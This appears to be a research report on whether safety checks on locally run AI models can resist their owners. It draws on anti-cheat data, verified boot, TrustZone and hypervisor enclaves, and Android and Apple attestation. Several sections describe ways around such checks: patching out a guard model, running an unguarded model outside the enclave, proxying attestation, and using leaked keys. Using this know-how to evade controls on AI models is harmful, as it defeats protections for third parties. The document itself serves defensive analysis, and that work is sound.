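Cheats also tended to be less reliable in games with better defences. Over 37 days, sellers listed the average cheat for *Valorant* as working 50% of the time, compared with 86.2% for *Counter-Strike 2*. At those rates, a $100 monthly subscription costs $200 per month of working time in *Valorant* and $116 in *Counter-Strike 2*. Game updates caused some of the downtime. Half of the cheats the researchers were tracking for *The Finals* went down within a day of one small update.

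Every game except *Rainbow Six Siege* had at least one cheat that sellers listed as working throughout the period, so a customer willing to shop around could nearly always cheat.

A correlation across 11 games can't prove that stronger defences caused higher cheat prices, and the researchers had to use judgement to turn test results into scores. They also left out server-side analysis, so some of the effect attributed to software on the player's computer may come from the server. Still, cheats that are harder to build and maintain should cost more, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits the prices so well.

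Lawsuits have had a more limited effect. Several sites that the developer Bungie sued stopped selling cheats for *Destiny 2*, but all of them kept selling cheats for other games.

Three members of the team, Collins, Muench and Chothia, presented a newer work, *Watching the Watchers*, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. It argues that anti-cheat makers often respond to new attacks faster than the companies that protect computers from malware. It also describes a defence that gives each player's computer a slightly different version of the game and changes that version at intervals. A cheat maker then has to build a separate cheat for each version or write one that can adapt to all of them, which is harder.

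If an AI developer did the same with the program around a guard model, one person's patch might not work on anyone else's device. This would weaken the assumption that a single published tool works for every owner. This defense wouldn't help once someone had copied the main model's weights, because the weights run just as well in a different program.

Developers of cheats and anti-cheat software have both moved their code from user mode to the kernel to get below the other side's, and some cheats now use separate hardware. The researchers expect the two sides to compete next in the hypervisor, a layer of software that can run beneath the operating system.

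### A year of *Battlefield 6*

EA's anti-cheat software, Javelin, has the longest detailed public record. EA measures Javelin's success mainly by the match infection rate, the percentage of matches affected by at least one cheater. EA counts both confirmed and suspected cheaters, including people it doesn't have enough evidence to ban.

Cheaters affected about 2% of matches in the week after release. The share of matches affected can make cheating look more common than it is among players. If a match has 64 players and cheaters join matches at random, one cheater in about 3,200 players is enough to affect 2% of matches, and one in about 1,250 is enough to affect 5%.

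The table shows how the rate changed within each month when EA first reported it, and how many times Javelin blocked an attempt to cheat or tamper with the game.

| Month | Match infection rate | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.53% → 2.03% → 3.09% | 580,389 |
| January 2026 | 2.38% → 3.60% | 384,918 |
| February | 3.72% → 5.01% → 2.30% | 256,263 |
| March | 2.53% → 3.27% | 333,832 |
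| April | 2.39% → 4.95% → 4.68% | 168,568 |
| May | 4.81% → 5.61% → 3.14% → 5.09% | 218,695 |
| June | 5.52% → 6.59% | 226,592 |
| July (new method) | 4.62% → 5.74% → 4.76% | 277,649 |
| August | 4.64% → 2.89% → 3.24% | 327,756 |
| September | 3.51% → 3.64% → 3.27% → 3.41% | 439,945 |

The number of blocked attempts is hard to interpret by itself because it rises both when Javelin gets better at blocking and when more people try to cheat. The count had already reached 2.39 million about a month after release. The smallest monthly total came in April 2026, while the infection rate was climbing.

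The infection rate has a similar problem, because better detection can raise it. In January, EA learned to detect six more "stealth" cheats, which help a player so discreetly that opponents rarely report them. Matches with these cheaters, which had looked clean before, now counted as infected. EA gives this as one of two main reasons the rate rose that month, along with a new way of speeding up bans.

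EA also revises old figures as it learns more about who was cheating. It first put the rate for 31 December at 3.09% and later lowered it to 2.28%. When EA began the monthly reports, it warned that its figures would rise and fall as both sides changed their methods.

The largest correction came in the summer. The rate had been rising without any matching change in the cheating groups that EA follows, partly because some honest players were so good, especially in vehicles, that other players kept reporting them. EA now leaves out people who have been reported for a long time but who repeatedly pass a manual review and show no other sign of cheating. *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that this change cut the figure for the end of June from 6.59% to 4.62%.

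So the increase from 2% to 6.59% overstates how much cheating grew. But the rate was still 3.41% at the end of September, even though the new method leaves out more people than the one EA used at launch. Cheating probably became more common, or at least affected a larger share of matches, which would happen if honest players left and cheaters stayed.

EA also changed the game itself by adding a ranked mode in May, which gave players more to gain from cheating. In *Apex Legends*, another of its shooters, EA finds that the infection rate is 50% to 80% lower in unranked modes than in ranked ones.

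Short-term changes in the rate are more informative than the long trend because they show how long a new defence helps. EA released new detections in February, when the rate was 5.01%, and ten days later it was 2.30%. In March, EA released only a few more and saved others for the next season, and the rate rose slowly. EA reported that it had reached 4.95% by 19 April.

In May the gain disappeared faster. EA turned on several features it had been holding back, and the rate fell from 5.61% on the 11th to 3.14% on the 19th. Most cheat makers then switched to faking compliance with the game's TPM requirement, and by the end of the month, 12 days later, the rate had risen to 5.09%, erasing about four fifths of the improvement.

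They could do this because EA had made exceptions to the game's requirement for version 2.0 of the TPM standard. Some motherboards didn't implement that version properly, and EA had let their owners play anyway. EA then decided to end the exceptions, but first spent several weeks warning the players who would lose access. It acknowledged in its June report that the warning period let the infection rate rise.

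Strict enforcement began at the end of August, after the match infection rate had already fallen to 2.89% (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%*), so enforcement can't explain that drop. The rate hardly moved in September, and EA said that new detections had helped to stabilise it (Kicevski, 2026, *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September*). The TPM requirement may have prevented a rise, but one month of figures isn't enough to tell.

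Some players don't believe EA's numbers. On the company's forum, Cru3lr4Ge argued that the rate seems to reflect only cheats EA has already detected, and that 2% doesn't match what players see. EA says the rate includes suspected cheaters. This answers the objection for cheaters who leave some sign, but the stealth cheats of January show that EA can miss those who don't.

*Apex Legends* has since moved to Javelin as well. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* that bans were 51% higher than under the previous system. The increase could reflect better detection, more cheating or both.

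### What honest players give up

Most of the people who run kernel anti-cheat software never cheat, and they carry its costs too.

The first concern is privacy. A program in the kernel can read anything on the computer, and players have to trust its maker not to. Collins and colleagues mention the strong backlash to Vanguard's release, partly because it runs all the time. Other kernel anti-cheat programs reduce this concern by running only while the game does. Windows Central notes that many critics also doubt that anti-cheat software needs such deep access. EA points to its results, and the Birmingham tests suggest that kernel access does usually help, but *Overwatch 2* shows that a company can do fairly well without it.

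A mistake in the kernel is also more serious than one in an ordinary program, because it can crash the whole computer or give an attacker control of it. In August 2026, EA traced an increase in crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat software, a test version of Windows and the processor's internal code, and worked with Microsoft and Intel on a fix. According to Collins and colleagues, Vanguard disables part of a Windows feature that protects the kernel from changes so that it can add its own protection. They still think a computer is almost never as secure as when its owner is playing *Fortnite* or *Valorant*. EA likewise tells players that the Windows security features it asks for are good for their machines in general.

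Some players couldn't take part in *Battlefield 6* because their hardware was too old for Secure Boot, according to Hitmarker's *Battlefield 6's launch week was 98% cheater-free, EA reports*. The PC version also runs only on Windows, although EA has been looking into anti-cheat software for Linux, according to Gerke's *Windows verliert Alleinstellungsmerkmal*. EA now prohibits controllers and programs that some disabled players relied on, because cheaters use them too. It recommends approved alternatives such as the Xbox Adaptive Controller.

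Ending the TPM exceptions affected 1.24% of active accounts. EA says most of those accounts were using the exceptions to get around its checks, so honest players made up less than 0.62% of active accounts. In a game with 10 million active accounts, that could still be tens of thousands of people. EA also lists two other Windows protections as requirements for its game, but it hasn't enforced them yet and may demand them only from suspicious players, in ranked matches or at tournaments.

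An AI developer who wanted this much control over users' laptops would face the same objections, probably from more people. Someone who dislikes kernel anti-cheat software can play another game, but they may need their laptop for work.

### What an offline model doesn't have

EA can enforce Secure Boot because nobody can play *Battlefield 6* online without EA's servers. An app that runs a local model could also require Secure Boot, but the computer's owner could patch out the check and keep using the model.

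Cheaters also risk losing their account and their progress in the game, and a hardware ban may make it hard to start again. EA says it bans most cheaters within their first few matches or hours of play. The owner of an offline model has no account to lose and can try out modifications without this risk.

Even a quick ban would come too late for some uses of AI. If EA had a 25% chance of catching a cheater in each match, the cheater would play four matches on average before being banned. Few people would pay $100 a month for a cheat that lasted four matches. But someone who wants instructions for making a poison may need only one good answer from an AI, and they would still have it after a ban.

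EA relies heavily on other players to find cheaters. In a 64-player match, up to 63 people may notice that someone's aim is too good, and they have a reason to report it. But only the user sees what a local model writes, and if the answer contributes to a crime, the victims may never learn that a model was involved.

The link between stronger anti-cheat defences and higher cheat prices may not carry over to local models. People pay for cheats by the month because each game update can break them and someone has to repair them. A modified model doesn't need repairs and can be copied for free, so a better local check might raise only the cost of producing the first copy.

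The comparison is more encouraging when a local model acts through an online service. If an assistant on a phone sends someone a threatening message, the recipient can report it, and the messaging company can close the user's account even if the user has removed every safety check from the phone.

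## Can secure hardware keep a check beyond the owner's reach?

An offline model never has to contact a server, so any check on its owner must be enforced on the device itself. Software alone can't guarantee that, but hardware might. Verified boot controls which operating system starts. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of the processor isolated from the main operating system and designed to protect code and keys even from that system.

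### How verified boot works

When an iPhone turns on, it first runs code from the Boot ROM, a small memory whose contents are permanently set at the chip factory. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* explains that this code contains an Apple public key and that Apple signs each later piece of startup software. The phone checks each piece before continuing.

Android phones do much the same. According to Android's *Device state*, the manufacturer keeps a private signing key to itself and puts the matching public key in storage that nobody can alter. Android describes these checks in its documentation for device makers:

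1. The phone loads the kernel and computes its hash, a kind of checksum.
2. It compares the hash with an expected value that carries the manufacturer's signature. If the two differ, Android doesn't start.
3. The system files are too large to load at once, so the phone checks them piece by piece as it reads them. If a piece has changed, the phone restarts and then refuses to use that piece.
4. The phone refuses any version older than the latest one on record, because an old version has a valid signature but may contain known flaws.

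So an owner who edits a guard model stored among these system files can't use the edited copy. But verified boot doesn't cover models that an app downloads later, and it doesn't stop someone from exploiting a flaw to take over the running kernel.

Some Android phones, including Google's Pixels, let the owner opt out of verified boot. Once the owner confirms the choice on the phone, it deletes all personal data and will then start any operating system. Android's *Boot flow* recommends a warning screen at every start. A Pixel owner can also install their own key and lock the phone again, and verified boot then protects the operating system the owner chose. On such a phone, verified boot protects well against thieves and malware, but the owner can still remove a safety check in the operating system by installing a different one.

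### What an enclave isolates, and where the keys are

TrustZone, the usual enclave on phones with Arm processors, divides the processor into a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world. The secure world can read all memory, but the hardware stops the normal world from reading the secure world's memory, even if the owner has complete control of the kernel.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TZ-LLM*, use TrustZone to hide a language model's weights from the person who owns the phone:

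1. The phone stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. It also stores the key to the weights, encrypted with a second key that the hardware protects.
3. Only the secure world's operating system can decrypt the first key, and it gives that key only to the program that runs the model.
4. This program decrypts the weights into secure memory and does the computation there.

The owner can copy the encrypted files but can't use them. The phone still holds everything needed to run the model, but rooting the phone no longer gives the owner access to it.

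Newer Android phones can instead use a protected virtual machine, a small, separate computer created in software. A hypervisor stops Android from accessing its memory. Android's *AVF architecture* explains that the hypervisor has more privileges than the Linux kernel, so taking over the kernel isn't enough to read that memory.

Android starts the virtual machine, so an owner who controls Android could try to set the virtual machine up wrongly. According to Android's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware*, the hypervisor guards against this by making sure that its own firmware runs first. This firmware checks the setup and the signature on the virtual machine's kernel, then derives secrets that depend on which software the phone started with and whether its bootloader was locked. A company could tie a model's key to those secrets, so that a phone with an unlocked bootloader could run any operating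 system but couldn't decrypt the model.

### What the maker has to get right

An enclave is a modern attempt to meet Anderson's 1972 conditions, one of which is that the mechanism must be small enough to test completely. According to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities. The secure-world operating system that Wang and colleagues used has about 17,000 lines. To let the secure world use the phone's AI accelerator, they wrote a driver that does only the essential work and has about 1,000 lines, compared with about 60,000 in the ordinary driver.

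Small size helps only if the rest of the design is sound. The maker has to keep its signing key secret and get the Boot ROM right the first time, because no update can change it. Other chips in a phone can read memory without going through the processor, so the maker has to block that access too. The secure world also still depends on the normal one for files, memory and processor time. Wang and colleagues therefore check everything the normal world supplies, because the owner could falsify it.

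There is some evidence that a device maker can put a check beyond the owner's reach. *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announced in August 2025 that Google's hypervisor had passed a certification that includes attacks by expert testers at the highest level of the standard. Google also said that many other enclaves had only lower certifications or none. But the hypervisor's certificate doesn't cover a language-model program running on top of it, and that program has to process any text the owner types.

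App developers can't easily build such protection themselves. Android lets an app create a protected virtual machine only with special permission, and the machine starts only from an image that Google or the phone's maker has signed.

### Can a whole language model fit inside?

TrustZone's designers intended it for small programs, such as ones that handle keys or payments. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts TrustZone's secure memory at 10 to 32 megabytes. LiteLMGuard, the guard model with 15 million parameters, could fit if each parameter took one byte. Llama-3-8B needs 7.9 gigabytes at that precision, about 250 times the upper limit.

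Phones can give TrustZone more memory, but the memory has to be in a few unbroken blocks, and other apps' data usually occupies parts of that space. On the test board that Wu and colleagues used, clearing 8 gigabytes took 6.4 seconds. Code running in TrustZone also normally has no access to the AI accelerator. Without it, Llama 3.1 8B took 30 seconds to process a 128-token prompt, compared with 1.9 seconds for the unprotected model.

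Recent designs avoid most of this delay. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so TZ-LLM starts computing with the early layers while it loads and decrypts the later ones. It also lets the two worlds take turns with the accelerator. On realistic prompts, it took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to begin an answer than an unprotected model that also had to load from storage, and it wrote 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, TZ-LLM could take up to 8.5 times as long to begin, mostly for short prompts.

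FlexServe uses a hypervisor to hide memory one small page at a time, so the phone doesn't have to clear an unbroken block. This cut the time from 6.4 seconds to less than 0.6. Models with up to 8 billion parameters generated text about 3% more slowly than without protection, and other programs kept 97.2% of their normal performance.

Both teams used development boards with 16 gigabytes of memory, so a production phone may not match these figures exactly. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model is larger than most models that phones run today, and speed no longer looks like the main obstacle.

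### What partial protection leaves exposed

Many earlier designs ran only part of the model in the enclave and the rest on faster, unprotected hardware. In one common split, the enclave handles only the non-linear layers. *TEESlice* (2024) explains that this split is appealing because these layers require less computation than the other candidates for protection, at under 5% of the total.

However, *Amulet* (2025) points out that the exposed part also contains much of what the model learned. If the developer started from a public model, an attacker can use it to help work out what the enclave hides. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) concludes that designers should choose what to protect based on what the attacker already knows, rather than on which layers take the fewest resources to protect.

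Splitting a model between an enclave and outside hardware also puts trained refusals at risk, because the owner can change the exposed layers. The enclave can check that the outside hardware computed its part correctly, as a system called Slalom does for some layers. But the outside hardware still receives the weights for those layers in readable form, so the owner could copy them and run the copy without the enclave's checks.

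### Guard, model and keys have to stay together

Since a small guard fits in an enclave much more easily than a large model, a developer might protect only the guard. Its weights and verdicts would be safe from tampering, but the main model would still be in ordinary memory, where the owner could run it without calling the guard.

Signing the verdict doesn't fix this. FlexServe signs each answer to show which request produced it, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls the kernel can still change what an ordinary app displays or alter the app to skip the signature check.

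To restrain the owner, the developer has to bind the parts together:

1. The device stores the main model's weights only in encrypted form.
2. The enclave gets the key only if it is running the approved program, which includes the guard.
3. The main model runs inside the enclave, so an unchecked answer exists only in secure memory.
4. The enclave releases an answer only after the guard has approved it.

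The owner then never has the main model in a usable form without the guard, much like someone who uses a cloud model. An enclave with suitable storage could also count failed attempts, because the same kind of record that blocks old versions of Android can stop the owner from resetting the count.

*KNOX* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for AI agents on servers. The program that plans a task, the program that carries it out and the monitor that checks each action all run inside one enclave on an Intel processor. The monitor blocks any action that an approved policy doesn't permit.

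Binding delays answers for ordinary users. FlexServe returns each word as soon as the model produces it, but a guard that checks whole answers would have to withhold every word until the answer is complete. At 10 tokens a second, a 300-token answer would appear only after 30 seconds. The guard could check shorter pieces, but it would then release the beginning of an answer before it could check the rest.

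The enclave would also have to reject any adapter that the developer hasn't approved, so a personal adapter would have to be trained inside the enclave and pass a safety test there. The guard would still make mistakes. Oesch and colleagues note that isolation does not make a model better at handling misleading inputs.

### The owner can still load another model

Even perfect binding protects only one model. The owner can stop using that model and run another, such as Gemma 4 or a model without refusals, as an ordinary program outside the enclave. Like refusal training, binding therefore matters mainly for a model that is more dangerous than the free alternatives.

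AttestLLM tries to close this gap by letting a device run only models that the device's maker has approved. The maker hides a mark in each layer of an approved model. While the model runs, the enclave repeatedly checks a few random layers for their marks and resets the device if any are missing. Suppose someone has altered one layer of a 32-layer model and the enclave checks four layers at a time. A single round has a 28/32, or 87.5%, chance of missing the change, but the chance that 20 rounds all miss it is only about 7%.

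Zhang and colleagues designed AttestLLM against dishonest resellers who replace the model on a device before selling it, and they assume the operating system is trustworthy. An owner with full control can compromise the operating system. On a laptop, the owner could also run another model in a program that AttestLLM doesn't watch. To prevent this, the maker would have to approve every program that could run a language model, which means controlling nearly all the software on the machine.

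### How long has locked hardware held?

Games consoles come close to that level of control, and their record is much better than that of copy protection on PCs. Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and no public method for playing pirated games on it appeared for more than ten years. The PlayStation 3 came out in November 2006 and was not broken until August 2010, when a device for running copied games went on sale. By January 2011, hackers had also published keys that Sony used to sign software, and Sony sued.

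The Nintendo Switch came out in March 2017, and in April 2018 researchers disclosed a flaw in its permanent startup code. Nintendo could correct the flaw in new consoles but couldn't repair the ones it had already sold.

Secure hardware can resist tampering by its owner for years, sometimes for a console's whole commercial life, but one early mistake can end that protection. Console makers also have advantages that an AI developer lacks. They design the machine, approve every game and sell only a few versions of the hardware, and the owner can't simply run someone else's software instead.

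Leaked model weights would also spread further than pirated console games. Those games usually need a modified console or an emulator, whereas decrypted weights run on any computer with enough memory. If a developer ships the same model on ten phone designs, the weights stay secret only until one design is broken. If each design has a 90% chance of staying secure for three years, and the designs share no flaws, the chance that all ten stay secure is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

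Physical access is the other weak point. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke the guarantees of leading server-processor enclaves, including Intel's and AMD's. Intel and AMD don't design these enclaves to resist such attacks. That may be reasonable for a data centre, but a phone's owner always has physical access. Wang et al. and Wu et al. also exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, along with attempts to infer secrets from signs such as timing. Wang et al. add that TrustZone doesn't require a phone to encrypt its memory.

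These designs are still useful despite the exclusions, because few owners have the skill or equipment for a physical attack. Oesch and colleagues propose that anyone who calls a device secure should say how much time and equipment the attacker has and how many devices they have captured. Resistance to malware may be enough for a check that protects the owner, but the relevant attacker for a secret shared by millions of phones is a well-equipped laboratory that can buy as many phones as it needs.

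### Should a computer have secrets from its owner?

People have argued about this since the early 2000s, when a group of technology companies promoted "trusted computing", a plan to give each computer a key that neither its software nor its owner could read. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing" because the machine would enforce other people's rules against its owner.

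Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher (not the author of the 1972 report), worried about who would hold this power. A court could order a software company to delete a document from everyone's computer. A company could also encrypt customers' files so that only its own programs could open them, making it very expensive to switch to a competitor.

Some critics proposed a compromise called owner override. An owner who was physically at the computer could lift its restrictions and choose what it reported to other computers about its software. Malware would not have this option. The companies refused, arguing that nobody could then rely on what another person's computer reported.

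There is a good case for hardware that the owner can't fully control. Such hardware keeps a thief from reading the keys on a stolen phone, and keeps malware from reading them even after taking over the operating system. It can also protect people who have no say in what the owner does. For example, a check meant to prevent a nerve agent attack doesn't protect the potential victims if the would-be attacker can override it.

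But hardware that enforces a refusal to help with nerve agents would enforce a refusal to help with a banned political pamphlet just as well. Encryption would also make it harder for outsiders to find out what the guard blocks. A developer could partly address this by publishing the guard and encrypting only the main model, but that would make the guard easier to get past.

The critics have more to fear the more of the machine the maker locks. An enclave that holds one company's model can leave owners free to unlock the phone and install anything else, though they would lose access to that model. This restricts owners fairly little, but it also lets them run a model that never refuses. Preventing that would require a computer that runs only approved models, and whoever approved them would have much of the power that Ross Anderson warned about.

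## Can a phone prove to a server that it has not been modified?

Verified boot and enclaves restrict what the owner can do on the phone. A server's operator also needs to know whether the phone contacting it still has these protections. The operator can't rely on the app to report this, because an owner who controls the operating system can make any program report that nothing has changed.

The usual method is attestation, in which the device sends a signed statement about its hardware and the software it is running, and a server checks it. The signing key is stored in hardware that the owner can't read, so the owner can't simply sign a false statement.

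### One exchange, step by step

Suppose an assistant app on an Android phone asks a company's server for access to a larger model, and the server wants to know about the phone first. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes the checks, and GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, publishes its own guide to them. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The server picks a new random number, the challenge, and sends it to the app.
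2. The app passes the challenge to the phone's keystore, the isolated hardware that creates and holds keys, and asks it for a new pair of keys.
3. The keystore keeps the private key. It puts the public key in a certificate, together with the challenge and the evidence: the result of verified boot, the key that signed the operating system, the date of the last security update, and the identity and version of the app.
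4. The keystore signs this certificate with another key, its attestation key.
5. The app sends the server the certificate and a chain of others that vouch for the attestation key. The chain ends in Google's root certificate, and the server already has a copy of that.
6. The server checks every signature, compares the root with its own copy, looks up whether Google has revoked any certificate in the chain, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent.
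7. The server compares the evidence with its own rules and decides what to do.

The challenge prevents an owner from saving a good answer, modifying the phone and then sending the saved answer. The chain lets the server assess a phone it has never dealt with, because the server only has to trust the root.

The keystore gets information about how the phone started from verified boot, not from Android, so an owner who installs a different operating system can't make the keystore report the original one. But if someone uses a flaw to take over Android after startup, the keystore still reports that the phone passed verification at startup. This is one reason for servers to check the date of the last security update, since an old date means that known flaws are probably still unpatched.

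If every check passes, Google vouches only that the key is in hardware Google believes to be secure and that the key has the properties listed in the certificate. A chain that ends in another root proves much less. Some phones that launched with Android versions before 7 sign with a key that anyone can read in Android's public source code.

### SafetyNet, Play Integrity and App Attest

Most developers who want attestation use a service that does much of this for them. Google's first such service was SafetyNet, which *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) dates to 2017. It collected evidence on the phone and sent it to Google's servers, which returned a signed verdict for the developer's server to verify. Google announced the end of SafetyNet in June 2022 and shut it down in January 2025.

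Its successor, Play Integrity, came out in February 2022. It also relies on Google's servers to turn the evidence into verdicts, and it covers more. One verdict is about whether the app is the unmodified version from Google Play, and another is about whether the user got it there. The verdict on the device has three levels. Since May 2025, according to Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices*, they have had these meanings on phones with Android 13 or later:

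| Level | What it means | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The check ran on a physical Android device that has key attestation | The owner has unlocked or rooted the device, or it is answering for another one |
| Device | The phone started with a locked bootloader and a certified manufacturer's version of Android | The last security update is years old |
| Strong | The same, and every part of the system has had a security update in the past year | Someone has used a newer flaw to take over the phone since it started |

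The developer's server receives the verdicts, and the developer, not Google, decides whether a phone that reaches only the basic level can log in, has to pass an extra check or is blocked.

Developers can also choose how fresh the evidence is. A "classic" request triggers a new assessment, which is slower but leaves less time for the phone to change between the check and the action. A "standard" request, available since July 2023, reuses some stored evidence and ties the result to one request to the developer's server.

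Apple's equivalent is App Attest. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, and answers a challenge from the developer's server. As Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* explains, the server verifies the answer and extracts the public key from it. The app then uses the private key to sign important requests, such as downloads of paid content. Apple also offers a fraud metric to help developers detect abuse, and *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) mentions new signals in iOS 27. Apple makes every iPhone, so its scheme doesn't depend on how carefully dozens of other manufacturers handle their keys.

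### How a valid answer can mislead

Attestation fails most simply when the app checks the verdict itself, because the phone's owner can patch the app to ignore the result, as with a guard model. Some developers who used SafetyNet made this mistake by generating the challenge or verifying the answer on the phone. Google now tells developers to validate on a separate server, because a compromised phone might accept evidence that it shouldn't.

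A modified phone might also forward the server's challenge to an intact phone and return that phone's answer. The signatures would be valid and the evidence accurate, but the evidence would describe the wrong phone. The challenge shows only that the answer is new. Google acknowledges that a device that reaches only the basic level could be acting as a proxy. Developers can also use Play Integrity to see when a device has requested an unusually large number of verdicts. That could expose a phone that answers for thousands of others, but probably not one that answers only for its owner's second phone.

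The verdict can also go out of date while the app is running. Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times*, point out that Play Integrity and App Attest measure the app and the system at or near launch and don't check later behaviour. They built a prototype that monitors the app from a small protected area inside the app's own memory, which could expose an attacker who hijacks the app while it is running. For frequent measurements, it had about one-fiftieth of the overhead of a separate monitoring process. But the design assumes that the operating system's kernel is trustworthy, so it doesn't help against an owner who has taken over the kernel.

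### Leaked keys and slow revocation

A leak of the attestation key itself is a more serious failure. Anyone with a copy can sign false evidence about any device, and a server can't tell it from genuine evidence until Google revokes the key.

For years, many phones shared each attestation key, because apps could have used a permanent key unique to one phone to recognise it and track its owner. To prevent this, Google required manufacturers to put the same key on at least 100,000 devices, according to the GrapheneOS FAQ, which a user quotes in the forum thread *GrapheneOS version 2025012600 released*.

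*Leaked Keyboxes*, a guide by the attestation software company A-SIT Plus, explains that some manufacturers didn't protect these keys properly. Google's rules forbid storing the keys unencrypted on phones sold to consumers, but Google can't fully automate its checks and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances.

A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys poorly suited to criminals who want to spread malware widely, because they would need a steady supply of keys that Google hasn't revoked yet, and phishing is cheaper. Leaked keys are more useful to people who tinker with their own phones, because a leaked key can make a modified phone pass attestation. They are therefore less of a concern for a bank worried about fraud against its customers than for anyone who wants attestation to restrain the phone's owner.

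Google publishes a list of revoked certificates, and servers are supposed to check it. Google typically adds a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, but it may wait longer if many phones depend on the key or if it can first give the affected phones new keys. Revoking a shared key locks out everyone whose phone uses it, possibly 100,000 or more people who did nothing wrong.

The several days begin only when Google notices the key. Reports from the modding community suggest that keys on sale usually last from days to a couple of weeks, because heavy use exposes them. Some sellers promise keys that work for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism. A key that one person uses quietly is harder for Google to notice, so it could probably last longer than keys sold openly.

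### New keys and a new root in 2026

Google's remedy is remote key provisioning. The factory records only public key material for each phone instead of installing a permanent attestation key, and the phone later gets short-lived certificates over the internet. *Attestation key provisioning server choice precisions for the noob that I am*, another GrapheneOS forum thread, explains that each app now gets a separate attestation key, so phones no longer have to share keys to protect their owners' privacy. Google can also revoke keys for a single device.

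Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote provisioning. Google created a new root certificate whose key uses the P-384 curve for ECDSA, a common type of digital signature. The new root was due to begin signing certificate chains on 1 February 2026, and phones with remote provisioning were to use only that root by 10 April. Google plans to add a key for ML-DSA, a signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

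Google states that key leaks affect only the older system. This should make false attestations much rarer on new phones, although a flaw in the secure hardware could still let someone misuse a key. The bigger problem is that older phones with factory keys can't switch to the new system, so they still use the old root. A server that accepts these phones also accepts false evidence signed with any leaked factory key that Google hasn't revoked, but refusing them turns away honest owners. Servers may face this choice for years.

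### How many apps use attestation

MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps, downloaded in April 2025, for traces of SafetyNet and Play Integrity. They found neither in about 90% of the apps.

| Category | Apps | Neither service | Only SafetyNet, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular (over a million downloads) | 69,312 | 86.7% | 30.3% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 89.7% | 75.8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 4,371 | 90.5% | 77.3% |
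| Government | 814 | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Games | 20,000 | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Random sample | 20,000 | 90.9% | 78.3% |

Although cheating is common in games, 95% of them use neither. This may be partly because many games have no online opponents to protect, and many apps of all kinds have no server that could act on a verdict.

The last column may be more worrying. Three quarters of the banking apps that had any attestation code had only SafetyNet, which had stopped working three months before MacDonald and Herwig collected the apps. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never relied on SafetyNet for anything essential or let users in when the check doesn't work. Either way, the bank could lose its check without its customers noticing.

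They then decompiled the apps that seemed to contain Play Integrity and confirmed it in 7,323 of them. In 6,982 of these, at least some of the Play Integrity code was in third-party libraries, software the developer had bundled with the app. The code was only in these libraries in 2,393 apps, and only in the developer's own code in 341. The most common source was Google's Firebase Authentication library, which handles logins. Such libraries often protect their makers' servers, so an app can contain Play Integrity without its developer having decided to check anything.

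In 1,042 of the 7,323 apps, MacDonald and Herwig found the Play Integrity library but no code that calls it. Their method also can't show what a server does with a verdict, so the share of apps that reject modified phones is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Adoption may have grown since April 2025, because newer apps in the sample used Play Integrity more often.

### Who decides which phones are trustworthy?

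GrapheneOS runs mainly on Google's Pixel phones, and its developers are the best-known critics of Play Integrity. They argue that a scheme with a shared root is only as secure as the weakest phone that Google has certified, since anyone who has a key from that phone can use it to vouch for any other. As an invented example, if a server trusts a root that covers 1,000 shared keys, and each key has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

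The developers also object that Play Integrity keeps out alternative operating systems, however secure they are. In *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, a forum thread from May 2026, they call their system far more secure than anything Google permits and complain that phones can pass after ten years without security patches. They argue that Google is enforcing its licensing terms, because it certifies only devices that come with its own apps and services.

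The criticism about patches is partly right. Keverenge (2026) confirms in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that phones with Android 12 or older can get even the strong verdict without recent updates. From Android 13 onwards, the strong verdict requires an update in the past year, but the device verdict doesn't. A phone that has long gone without updates can therefore pass a check that a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails.

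GrapheneOS users can't make contactless payments with Google Wallet, for example, and this is hardest on those in North America, where there are few alternatives. In 2026, some also lost the ability to control their cars through Volkswagen's app, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). The Android app for the European Union's digital identity wallet also enforces Play Integrity, so people may be able to carry their official documents only on a phone that Google approves.

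The GrapheneOS developers mainly propose that apps use Android's hardware attestation directly. The attestation certificate identifies the key that signed the operating system, so a server can accept GrapheneOS by adding its keys to a list. The Swiss banking apps Yuh and Swissquote do this, according to a comment from the project on LWN. But few app developers use hardware attestation directly for any purpose. *KeyDroid* (2025), a study of how Android apps store keys, found that apps requested an attestation certificate for only 0.98% of their keys.

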